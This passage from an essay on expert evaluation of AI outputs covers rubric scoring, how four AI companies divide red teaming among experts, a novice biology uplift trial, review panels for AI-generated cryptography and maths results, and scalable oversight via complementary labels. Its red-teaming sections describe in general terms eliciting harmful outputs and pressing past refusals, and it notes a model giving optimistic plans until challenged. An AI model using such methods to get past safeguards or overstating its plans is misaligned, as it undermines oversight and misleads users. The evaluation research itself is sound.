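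So a high rubric score does not show that an answer is safe. But the experiment doesn't show that a single overall judgement would do better, because nobody asked physicians which answer in each pair was better overall. A physician reading quickly might also miss a changed dose. Some of the results favour splitting the evaluation. HealthBench's broad criteria, which are closest to an overall judgement, separated the answers in each pair less well than its question-specific criteria (54% against 61%).

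Checking claims can catch some errors that a rubric misses. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs with tied scores, excluding errors of omission, and had a program check each claim in the answers against web searches. The program picked out the planted error as a claim in 89% of pairs and found it unsupported in 88% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It also found unsupported claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those may have been real errors, since nobody had verified the originals, but a specialist would still have to sort through them.

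Adding up points causes a separate problem, because good marks elsewhere can outweigh a dangerous fault. A plan that earns 45 of 50 possible points and loses 10 for an overdose still scores 70%. The developer can make any such fault fail the plan, whatever its total. The developer can also have one person read the whole plan, give an overall verdict, and report any serious fault that the rubric doesn't mention. If that reader often rejects plans with high scores, the rubric needs more criteria.

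### When too few people can judge

Very narrow matching can leave nobody to check the evaluator. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about hospital records, the only reviewer was an emergency physician who had also written the paper and designed the system under test. Hiding which version of the system had written each answer removed one source of bias, but with one reviewer, agreement between reviewers could not be measured. The physician's verdicts matched the automatic scorer's only 54% of the time, and the paper attributes most of the cases where the scorer wrongly failed an answer to errors in the answer key. A second physician would have to confirm those errors before anyone could be sure whether the first physician or the scorer was wrong.

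A small pool of specialists also limits how reliable their average score can be. If only five exist and each one's scores have a reliability of 0.3, the average of all five has a reliability of 5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 0.68, by the Spearman-Brown formula.

Several slightly broader evaluators can therefore be better than one narrow one. The invented cardiologists are each right 84% of the time. A majority vote of three would be right 93% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and about 90% if half of each one's mistakes came from a false belief all three shared. Three cardiologists cost $270, while one subspecialist who is right 88% of the time costs $240. But voting won't help if all three lack the same fact about pregnancy.

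If few people have the necessary knowledge, the developer can reserve them for the criteria that need it and have specialists in neighbouring fields judge the rest. The scarce experts can also write criteria for those specialists to apply, with someone else reviewing the criteria, as Hisada and colleagues did. If there is only one expert, the developer can present some items twice, weeks apart, to check whether the verdicts are stable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with atypia, or abnormal-looking cells, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Repeating items can reveal inconsistent judgements, but not a mistake that the expert makes both times.

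## Dividing red teaming among experts

Graders begin with a finished output, but red teamers have to think of requests that will make the system fail. If a red team lacks some piece of knowledge, it may miss a whole kind of failure, whereas graders with the same gap would mark some outputs wrongly. For example, a team without an obstetrician may never ask a medical system about a pregnant woman with heart failure, and so never learn that the system would wrongly leave her on lisinopril.

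The number of failures a team finds is also a poor guide to how many remain. Suppose two teams search the same system separately, and one finds 20 failures and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all failures, there are 30 in total, including 5 that neither team found. But this assumes that the second team was equally likely to find each failure. If both teams consist of security engineers, there could be dozens of medical failures that neither would find.

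Red teamers seem to leave large areas alone, including things that ordinary users ask about. In *STAR*, a paper on a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared conversations from three red-teaming efforts with conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. They sorted the conversations into 20 topics. Advice and recommendations accounted for 30% of the flagged conversations, but only 0.4% to 1.3% of those in each red-teaming effort. Users may have flagged many answers that were merely useless, so the red teams did not necessarily miss 30% of the harm.

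Organisers can steer the search through their instructions. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the company often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks, and can set the topics in advance when it wants more structured testing. Weidinger and colleagues generate detailed instructions automatically and argue that open-ended ones do not produce broader coverage. Their counts suggest that detailed instructions affect where testers concentrate but don't broaden coverage either. The three largest topics made up 56% of their conversations, compared with 52% in an earlier Anthropic effort and 43% in a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference.

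Developers often turn the failures they find into repeatable tests. OpenAI, for example, reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red teaming. Such a result shows progress only on failures that someone has already discovered. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's work, that benchmarks measure familiar kinds of harm, while red teaming can find new ones. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that it was often unclear what "red teaming" covered, and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

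### Three competences

Red teaming requires getting the system to show a behaviour, recognising whether the output is accurate, and judging what harm would follow. For example, a red teamer might pose as a patient and get a medical chatbot to recommend an unusual dose of a drug. Getting that recommendation takes skill with language models, such as knowing how to continue after a refusal. A pharmacist can tell whether the dose is wrong. Whether anyone would be hurt also depends on factors such as whether patients would follow the advice and whether a pharmacy would fill the prescription.

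An error can make an output more or less dangerous. A wrong dose endangers a patient who trusts it, but a wrong answer to someone planning an attack may make the attack fail. A red teamer who can't check accuracy may therefore mistake nonsense for a dangerous capability, or the reverse.

Someone who is good at getting AI systems to misbehave may still be a poor judge of technical content. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Yet Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in several operations the team needed outside specialists to assess content that neither its members nor a language model could evaluate. They found AI graders adequate for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

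Weidinger and colleagues found that skill at judging and skill at attacking are also separate in a less technical area. They asked red teamers to make a model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular demographic group, and members of that group made half of the attacks. Members succeeded about as often as outsiders. But when people judged the resulting conversations, members of the targeted group found hate speech in 50% and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. (For both kinds together, the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in one place and 39% in another, and neither fits the separate figures.) No independent evidence shows that the group's members were right, but the choice of judges clearly affects how many failures a developer counts.

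In technical fields, the first two competences are harder to separate. Some of Anthropic's science fellows helped red-team Claude Mythos 5.1 and found they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful information. The model tended to offer optimistic plans and revise them only when someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A red teamer who can't tell a weak answer from a strong one doesn't know which follow-up question to ask, and so may underestimate what the system can do.

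One person can therefore plausibly have the first two competences within a single specialty, after some practice with language models, but is unlikely to have them across medicine, cybersecurity and chemistry. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge the risk of an output and may need more effort to get past the safeguards.

### How four companies assign the work

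The companies divide the three jobs differently:

| Programme | Gets the behaviour | Checks accuracy | Judges harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Ahmad and colleagues) | Outside experts | The same experts | The same experts rate the risk, then staff compare it with company policy |
| Microsoft (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Its own red team | The team, with outside specialists for technical content | The team, with outside specialists for technical content |
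| Google DeepMind (Weidinger and colleagues) | 225 red teamers | Medical professionals and fact-checkers, on their own topics | Members of the targeted group, for hate speech and stereotypes |
| Anthropic | Mainly specialists in biology and chemistry | The same specialists | The same specialists |

OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test, and outside experts then refine or broaden them. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were misinformation and bias. Ahmad and colleagues do not give the size of the teams. Staff know the model best, so it is practical for them to choose first, but an area none of them thinks of may get no expert.

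Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who run into harmful behaviour by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when a user meets it this way than when someone worked to obtain it. The team was writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines cover what scenario to create, which replies count as risky and what harm each reply could do, which roughly correspond to the three competences. The team acknowledges gaps in language and culture. It tested one family of models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and did not know whether the results would hold for languages with less training data.

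Google DeepMind's method is the most formal. Each red teamer receives instructions that specify up to five things, such as the rule to break, how aggressively to try and the group to target. Two annotators then rate the conversation on a four-point scale and explain their ratings. If the ratings differ by at least two points, a third person reads the explanations and arbitrates. The method doesn't need separate workforces for attacking and judging, because participants can do both, though never on the same conversation. The trial produced 8,360 conversations. Of the 313 participants, 225 did red teaming and 286 did annotation or arbitration, so at least 198 did both.

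Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50. Some disagreements came from unclear instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype breaks the rule, and matching annotators more closely to items would not have resolved those. All the testing was in English. Weidinger and colleagues warn that such specific instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest offering the instructions as starting points instead.

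Anthropic's specialists each develop a scenario with the model, then score the model's uplift and the plan's feasibility. Uplift, the help that the model provides, ranges from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Feasibility ranges from 0 to 3. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts gave the model a 3 for uplift, meaning that it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time.

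Because each chemist did all three jobs, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone why they differed. The third chemist might have asked less effective questions, chosen a subject the model knew less about, noticed errors the others missed, or applied a stricter standard. Anthropic could distinguish between some of these explanations by having each chemist rate the others' conversations. If all three gave the third conversation a 0, the difference would come from the conversation rather than the marking.

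### What novices could do with the answers

A specialist who rates how much an answer would help a novice is making a prediction. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured the help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that detect dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled a workflow with potential for misuse. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

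The main question was how many participants would complete three core tasks. Specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) had made predictions, and the researchers had made their own assumptions when planning the trial.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
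| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but it made no significant difference. The published counts rule out a gain of more than about seven points, with 95% confidence. Only nine people finished the core tasks, however, so a large relative effect is still possible. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 implied by the forecasts.

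The models seemed to help with parts of the work. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

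The same models had done well on written biology tests, and leading models had beaten experts on some. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and discard bad suggestions, whereas a novice may not know that an answer is wrong or what to ask next. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

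Researchers also underestimated beginners. They had expected growing cells to be hard for them, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. An expert may therefore overestimate an answer's danger by mentally correcting its mistakes, or underestimate the danger by assuming that a novice couldn't carry out the steps.

The trial tested expert ratings only indirectly, since no specialists graded the answers that each novice received. It also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. As a precaution, Anthropic now treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. The difference between judging an answer and measuring its effect still applies to newer models.

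Users' opinions can't replace that measurement either. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with AI came to think it less helpful over the weeks, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with Anthropic's decision not to raise the model's biological risk level, but doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

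### Teams split by harm area and mixed teams

A developer with a dozen experts can group them by harm area, with separate teams for areas such as medicine, privacy and cybersecurity, or put one expert from each area on every team. Experts grouped by area can investigate their field in depth and check one another's verdicts, but they tend to miss failures that involve two areas. For example, a system might correctly explain a pregnant patient's treatment to a caller who has no right to know that she is pregnant. The medical team would find no medical error, and the privacy team might never ask a medical question.

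A mixed team is more likely to try that scenario, but it may miss failures that appear only after a long series of specialist questions. If the team has one obstetrician, nobody else can tell when the obstetrician is mistaken. The members may also drift towards scenarios they all understand.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there are three experts in each of four areas, and each expert has a 40% chance of finding a given failure in their own area.

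- In separate teams, three experts search each area independently and find a given failure there with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. They find none of the failures that involve two areas.
- In three mixed teams, the experts spend half their time on combined scenarios. Their chance of finding a failure within one area drops to 1 − 0.6^1.5, or 54%. If each team has a 30% chance of finding a given combined failure, the three together find it with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

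Mixed teams then find more failures overall if more than 27% of failures involve two areas. Nobody knows the true share, and a developer who has only used separate teams would be unlikely to discover it.

The need for secrecy is a reason to keep teams separate in the most hazardous fields. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can produce information that enables misuse, so a developer may not want a privacy lawyer to sit in on tests of biological risk.

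Developers can also split the work by skill, so that someone skilled with language models produces outputs and passes the worrying ones to a specialist. This has the same weakness as letting a generalist screen outputs for a specialist. Having the two people work together avoids this weakness, since the specialist sees the whole conversation and can suggest the next question.

Anthropic used such pairs in an exercise on defending crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with a language model expert for 16 hours. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists did notice more details, including a trade-off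 that the model had not mentioned. With only five teams, the result is weak evidence about specialists in general. The teams were also designing a defence rather than searching a system for failures, and every biologist worked with a partner.

No study seems to have compared separate, mixed and paired teams on the same system. To compare them, a developer could train a model to misbehave in known ways, some within one harm area and some across two. It could then randomly assign experts to the three arrangements and give each the same amount of time. Because the developer would know every planted failure, it could also measure what each kind of team missed, which isn't possible in ordinary red teaming.

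## Outputs that cross several specialties

Nobody can check every part of the pregnant patient's treatment plan alone. A developer might reasonably hope that a cardiologist, an oncologist, an obstetrician and a pharmacist can do it together. That hope rests on three premises:

1. Every claim in the output falls within the field of someone on the panel.
2. Each specialist catches the errors in their own field.
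3. If every part is correct, the whole is correct.

If all three are true, a plan that every specialist approves has no errors left in it.

### The premises and the treatment plan

Premise 1 is true of most of the plan. The oncologist can check the chemotherapy, and the obstetrician can check the replacement for lisinopril. But suppose the plan postpones chemotherapy until the second trimester. The oncologist can estimate how much the delay harms the patient, and the obstetrician can estimate how much it protects the fetus, but neither field can settle whether the protection justifies the harm. The premise also doesn't cover omissions, such as a plan that never mentions how a woman with a weak heart should give birth. The developer can reduce this problem by asking each specialist what is missing.

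Premise 2 is false if it means that specialists catch everything, since even the dermatopathologists in Piepkorn and colleagues' study often disagreed with the reference diagnosis. This weakness is the easiest to repair, because the developer can add a second specialist in the same field.

Premise 3 causes the most trouble. Suppose the oncologist's section prescribes two more cycles of doxorubicin at 50 mg/m² each. The patient has already had 300 mg/m², so this would bring her total to 400, the lower end of the lifetime limit. The cardiologist's section concludes that her heart can probably cope with the pregnancy, assuming she gets no more doxorubicin. An oncologist would find the dose within the limit, and a cardiologist would find the reasoning about her heart sound. Yet the plan puts her heart through pregnancy and more doxorubicin at once, which the cardiologist never approved.

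An interface error is an error in how two parts of an output fit together, and a specialist who reads only one part can miss it. For example, the dates in a treatment plan for a pregnant cancer patient can clash. Chemotherapy lowers blood counts for a few weeks, so if one section schedules a cycle for week 36 of pregnancy and another schedules the birth for week 37, the patient could give birth when she is most prone to infection and bleeding.

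Whether specialists notice an error that spans two fields depends on how the developer divides the checking. Terbutaline, a drug that can delay premature labour, acts on receptors that the heart drug carvedilol blocks. If a cardiologist checks only the carvedilol and an obstetrician checks only the terbutaline, both may miss the conflict. A pharmacist who receives the full list of drugs should notice it.

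### Counting the errors between parts

A calculation with invented figures shows how much interface errors could matter. Suppose a plan has six parts. Each has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and its reviewer catches nine in ten of those errors. Six parts make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and each pair has a 2% chance of an interface error that nobody is assigned to find. The expected numbers of missed errors per plan are:

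- Within parts: 6 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.06
- Between parts: 15 × 0.02 = 0.30

Five-sixths of the missed errors are between parts, although errors within parts were twice as common before the review. If all the errors are independent, about 30% of approved plans contain at least one missed error, but a developer who counted only errors within parts would put the figure at 6%.

The 2% chance per pair is a guess, but interface errors outnumber the missed errors within parts whenever that chance is above 0.4%.

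The table compares some ways to improve the review. The integrating reviewer reads the whole plan to find conflicts between its parts.

| Who reviews the plan | Missed within parts | Missed between parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six specialists who each catch 90% | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Six specialists who each catch 99% | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.306 |
| One broad reviewer who catches 60% of all errors | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
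| Six specialists who each catch 90%, and an integrating reviewer who catches half the interface errors | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Using nearly perfect specialists barely helps, but adding a mediocre reviewer who checks how the parts fit together removes over 40% of the missed errors. A single broad reviewer does as well as the six specialists, despite missing four times as many errors within individual parts. This comparison favours the broad reviewer, who would need to recognise conflicts between fields they know only moderately well.

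Matching reviewers to narrower specialties can make the problem worse. Dividing a plan among more reviewers leaves its errors unchanged, but some that would have fallen within one reviewer's part now span two. A cardiologist who specialises in pregnancy could see a conflict between the heart drugs and the timing of the birth, but a cardiologist and an obstetrician who each read only their own section could not.

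### When the parts do not interact

The expected number of missed errors is lower if some pairs of parts cannot conflict. For example, if each part depends only on the one before it, as in a report where data feed an analysis and the analysis feeds a recommendation, only five of the 15 pairs interact. The expected number of missed interface errors then falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the total from 0.36 to 0.16.

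With no interactions, only the 0.06 remains. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam don't interact, because a wrong answer about a hummingbird's tail doesn't affect an answer about databases. A developer can therefore give each question to a different specialist without making the grading less reliable.

Most pairs of parts in the treatment plan interact because all the parts concern one body. Counting only pairs may underestimate the risk, since three parts can also interact. Physicians call an ACE inhibitor, a diuretic and an anti-inflammatory painkiller taken together a "triple whammy" because the combination can injure the kidneys more than any two of them would. Six parts contain 20 groups of three, so if each group had a 0.2% chance of such an error, they would add another 0.04 expected errors.

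Before hiring anyone, a developer can estimate which pairs of sections someone needs to compare by listing the information they share. Two sections need comparing if, for example, both use the patient's doxorubicin total, date of birth or blood pressure. Pairs that share nothing can probably be skipped, although the list can miss a connection that nobody on the staff knows about.

### Tumour boards

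Hospitals already have a routine for cases that cross specialties. At a tumour board, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists meet to discuss a patient with cancer and recommend treatment. In one study cited by Lysack and colleagues, review by a head and neck tumour board changed the diagnosis, stage or treatment plan of 27% of patients.

A tumor board brings in better specialists and also makes them talk to one another. Newman, Guest and colleagues (2006) separated these two benefits in *Changes in Surgical Management Resulting From Case Review at a Breast Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board*. The board changed the recommended surgery for 77 of 149 patients (52%). New readings of scans led to changes for 11% of patients, and new readings of tissue for 9%. For 34%, the recommendation changed after surgeons and oncologists discussed the case, without any new readings.

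Discussion therefore accounted for more changes than rereading did, as the calculation about pairs would predict. But not all of those changes corrected interface errors. Some may reflect disagreement between surgeons, and the study did not establish that the new recommendations were better.

Evidence that boards improve patients' care is much weaker. *Tumor Boards and the Quality of Cancer Care* (Keating, Landrum and colleagues, 2013) compared American veterans' hospitals with and without boards on 27 measures of care and survival. Having a board was associated with only seven of the measures, not always in the expected direction, and with only one after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison was crude, since a hospital with a board may not discuss every patient there. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that bringing specialists together is enough to improve care.

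The information specialists pass to one another also matters. At the hospital that Lysack and colleagues studied, a neuroradiologist reread every outside scan before the weekly board meeting. The researchers gave a surgeon the original and the second report for each of 94 patients and asked what treatment he would recommend. He answered "don't know" for 57 of the original reports but only 32 of the second ones. In 28 cases, he answered "don't know" after the original report but recommended surgery or radiotherapy after the second. The surgeon could tell which reports were second opinions, so he may have trusted them more. But the neuroradiologist had apparently learned what a surgeon needs from a report.

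The experiment left out most other interactions because Lysack and colleagues told the surgeon to assume that the patient was otherwise healthy and had no contraindications. Those assumptions are reasonable for measuring the value of a scan report, but they are false for a pregnant woman with heart failure. A developer who asks specialists to judge their parts "all else being equal" will miss the errors that arise where those parts interact.

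### Grant proposals that cross fields

Reviewers may also be too quick to reject work that spans several fields. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which funds basic research in every discipline. They scored each proposal by how evenly it drew on different fields and how far apart those fields were, so an even mix of chemistry and history would score higher than a mix of two branches of chemistry. More interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding, even after the researchers accounted for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution.

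Bromham and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so interdisciplinary proposals may be funded less often because they are weaker on average. It is hard to do good work in two fields at once. But the review process alone could also lower their funding rate, because a proposal that has to satisfy reviewers from several fields has more chances to fail. Similarly, if six specialists each check one part of a treatment plan and independently reject 5% of sound parts, and the developer requires all six to approve, 26% of sound plans will fail.

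Reviewers may also mark a part down because it is ordinary in their own field, even when its value comes from how it combines with the other parts. The grant data can't show how often this happens. For AI outputs, a developer could ask each specialist to separate errors that would harm someone from unremarkable work, and reject a plan only for the harmful errors.

### What an integrating reviewer must know

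An integrating reviewer needs to know which assumptions about the other parts each part depends on, which combinations are dangerous, and which specialist to ask, but doesn't need to be able to write each part. This is close to what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, except that it spans several fields, and Collins needed decades to acquire it in one.

Specialists can make the integrating reviewer's job easier by writing down the conditions of their approval. The cardiologist might write "safe for her heart if she receives no more doxorubicin and her blood pressure stays below a given level". The reviewer then compares each condition with the rest of the plan. The reviewer must read carefully but needs hardly any cardiology to notice that the oncologist has prescribed more doxorubicin. When a condition fails, the cardiologist and the oncologist need to discuss it, because neither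 can fix the plan alone.

This procedure finds only conflicts that somebody thought to mention. A cardiologist who has never treated a patient during chemotherapy might not think to rule out more doxorubicin, so a reviewer who only compares lists would miss the conflict. The reviewer therefore needs to know the common combinations well enough to ask about missing conditions. The best reviewer for this plan might be an obstetrician who specializes in high-risk pregnancies and often works with cardiologists, helped by a pharmacist for the drugs.

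A developer can test candidates by taking plans whose parts specialists have approved, changing one date or dose so that the parts conflict, and seeing who notices. Each changed part should still look correct by itself, or the test would measure ordinary specialist knowledge.

### The lattice panel

In November 2026, a group of cryptographers had to assess AI-generated results whose importance depended on several fields. Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to study lattice cryptography, which protects data using problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers hope that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve these problems. NIST, the US standards agency, has based two standards on them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

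The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) has 21 members. Most work at universities in the United States, Europe and Singapore, and a few have ties to companies such as IBM. Some, including Chris Peikert and Daniele Micciancio, are leading specialists in lattices. Others come from neighbouring areas, so the panel's expertise was broader than the subject of the papers. For example, Matthew Green works on applied cryptography, and Ryan Williams studies the limits of computation.

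Anthropic shared drafts with several CIRG members on November 16, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), and published four papers two weeks later. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic also sent drafts to the US government. CIRG has not published which members checked which results, or whether anyone was assigned to fit the findings together.

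Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026) adds a few details, but it is an AI-written summary of one person's account. Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that around 20 lattice specialists had met at MIT, and that Anthropic then distributed about 26 results. He thought there were too many reviewers and blamed this for leaks that fed rumours about broken encryption. If he is right, adding specialties to a panel on a sensitive subject covers more of the possible interactions but also raises the risk of a leak, because more people know the secret.

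#### Two true statements and a false conclusion

The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about module lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. A module lattice consists of k components, each of degree n. Leaving out less important factors, the algorithm's running time is

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed while n grows, this increases far more slowly than the exponential time that cryptographers had expected.

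A fast quantum algorithm exists for module lattices, and ML-KEM relies on module lattices, so someone could easily but wrongly conclude that ML-KEM is broken. The algorithm's advantage appears as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security by increasing k, which is in the exponent of the algorithm's running time. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical.

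To reach this verdict, CIRG needed to understand the algorithm, the standards' parameters and the resources quantum computation requires. A lattice theorist could confirm the running time without knowing which values of n and k the standards use, and an engineer who knew those values might not understand why they matter. CIRG's statement connects the running time to the values, so at least one member must have acted, formally or not, as an integrating reviewer.

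The panel also used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how many operations it would take, but did not report who checked the estimate. An error there would have to be enormous to make the attack practical today. But according to Drake, Anthropic cut its own estimate from about 2^10,000 operations to about 2^1000 before publication. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with CIRG's view that the attack still needs far more than 2^1000 operations.

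#### What the panel left open

CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. It advises organisations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, to choose the highest security level they can, and to make their systems easy to change. It also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort the companies spent on each. Without that record, a panel can judge the attacks a company found but not how hard the company looked for others.

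Working out the consequences takes longer than checking the theorem. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) expected it to take "weeks or months" to determine what the results mean for standards and existing systems. Ryan, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, advised users of the standards to do nothing for now, because rushing to replace their encryption could lead to a mistake that exposes data. That advice depends on another specialty, running secure systems in practice.

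### Seven hundred papers at once

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 had the opposite problem because it contained far more results than any panel could read in two weeks. The company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers, in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported solving special cases of another 27%. The papers range from number theory to mathematical physics.

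Individual mathematicians found the first errors quickly. Within two days, the public record showed that more than a dozen papers had been revised and three removed over a sign error, according to a Verge report cited in Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026). Two days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones. Together these are about 2% of the papers, but that isn't an error rate because nobody knows how many of the others had been read closely by then. Leech and colleagues add that repairs are normal in research at this level.

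Programs did much of the remaining checking. OpenAI had formal proofs in Lean for 300 main results, about 42% of the 719 papers left after the withdrawals. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. According to Leech and colleagues, no one had confirmed as of October 10 that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A month later, this check was still incomplete. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the program has not confirmed the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, so the error would be the reader's if they assumed that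 a machine-checked proof certified the paper it accompanied. As of November 12, nobody had systematically compared the Lean statements with the written ones for many of the papers, although Xena sees no reason to expect the comparisons to fail.

Comparing the Lean code with the paper takes someone who can read both Lean and the paper's mathematics. An algebraist might confirm that the paper is correct and a programmer might confirm that the code runs, without either noticing that the paper and the code prove different theorems. An integrating reviewer does the same kind of comparison on a larger scale.

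The papers without Lean code need ordinary referees. First Proof's referees spent roughly 12 hours per solution. At that rate, 722 papers would take about 8,700 hours, or 18 meetings like the one where 30 mathematicians graded 39 solutions. Even if Lean removed 300 papers from the list, the rest would take more than ten such meetings, and the organisers would need suitable specialists for each paper.

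Most of these papers can go to separate referees, because nearly all of the about 260,000 pairs among the 722 papers are unrelated. But some results depend on others, as the removal of three papers over one sign error suggests, and these dependencies can cross fields. CIRG mentions new attacks on structured lattices, separate from Anthropic's, that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. To check those attacks, a cryptographer needs a specialist in computational complexity to confirm the refutation and someone who understands both fields to confirm that the attacks use it correctly.

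## Using experts who can only rule answers out

A specialist who doesn't know the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease might be sure that it isn't a heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama propose using such rejections to estimate an AI system's accuracy.

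A complementary label marks one particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one, as an ordinary label would. Researchers have mostly studied complementary labels as a cheap way to label training data. Yin and colleagues want to use them for scalable oversight, on questions that span too many fields for any single expert to supply the right answer.

### One specialist and one question

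The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option falls in a different specialist's field. Suppose an AI system reads the records of patients with chest pain and says whether the cause lies in the heart, the lungs, the digestive system, or the muscles and ribs. That makes K = 4 options, and the developer recruits a specialist for each. For every patient:

1. The developer picks one of the four specialists at random.
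2. The specialist answers a single question, such as "Is the cause in the heart?"
3. If the answer is yes, the developer records an ordinary label.
4. If the answer is no, the developer records a complementary label.

The specialists don't need to know what else might be wrong with the patient. Selecting the specialists at random makes each wrong option equally likely to be the one rejected. If they could decide which option to reject, they might pick the most obviously wrong one, which a competent AI system would rarely choose, so the system would look more accurate than it is.

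### From rejections to accuracy

Let A be the system's true accuracy, and let q be the share of rejections in which the system had avoided the rejected option. When the system is right, it always avoids the rejected option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has rejected one of the same K − 1 options at random. The two match with probability 1 / (K − 1), so the system picks the rejected option this often:

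1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimate:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

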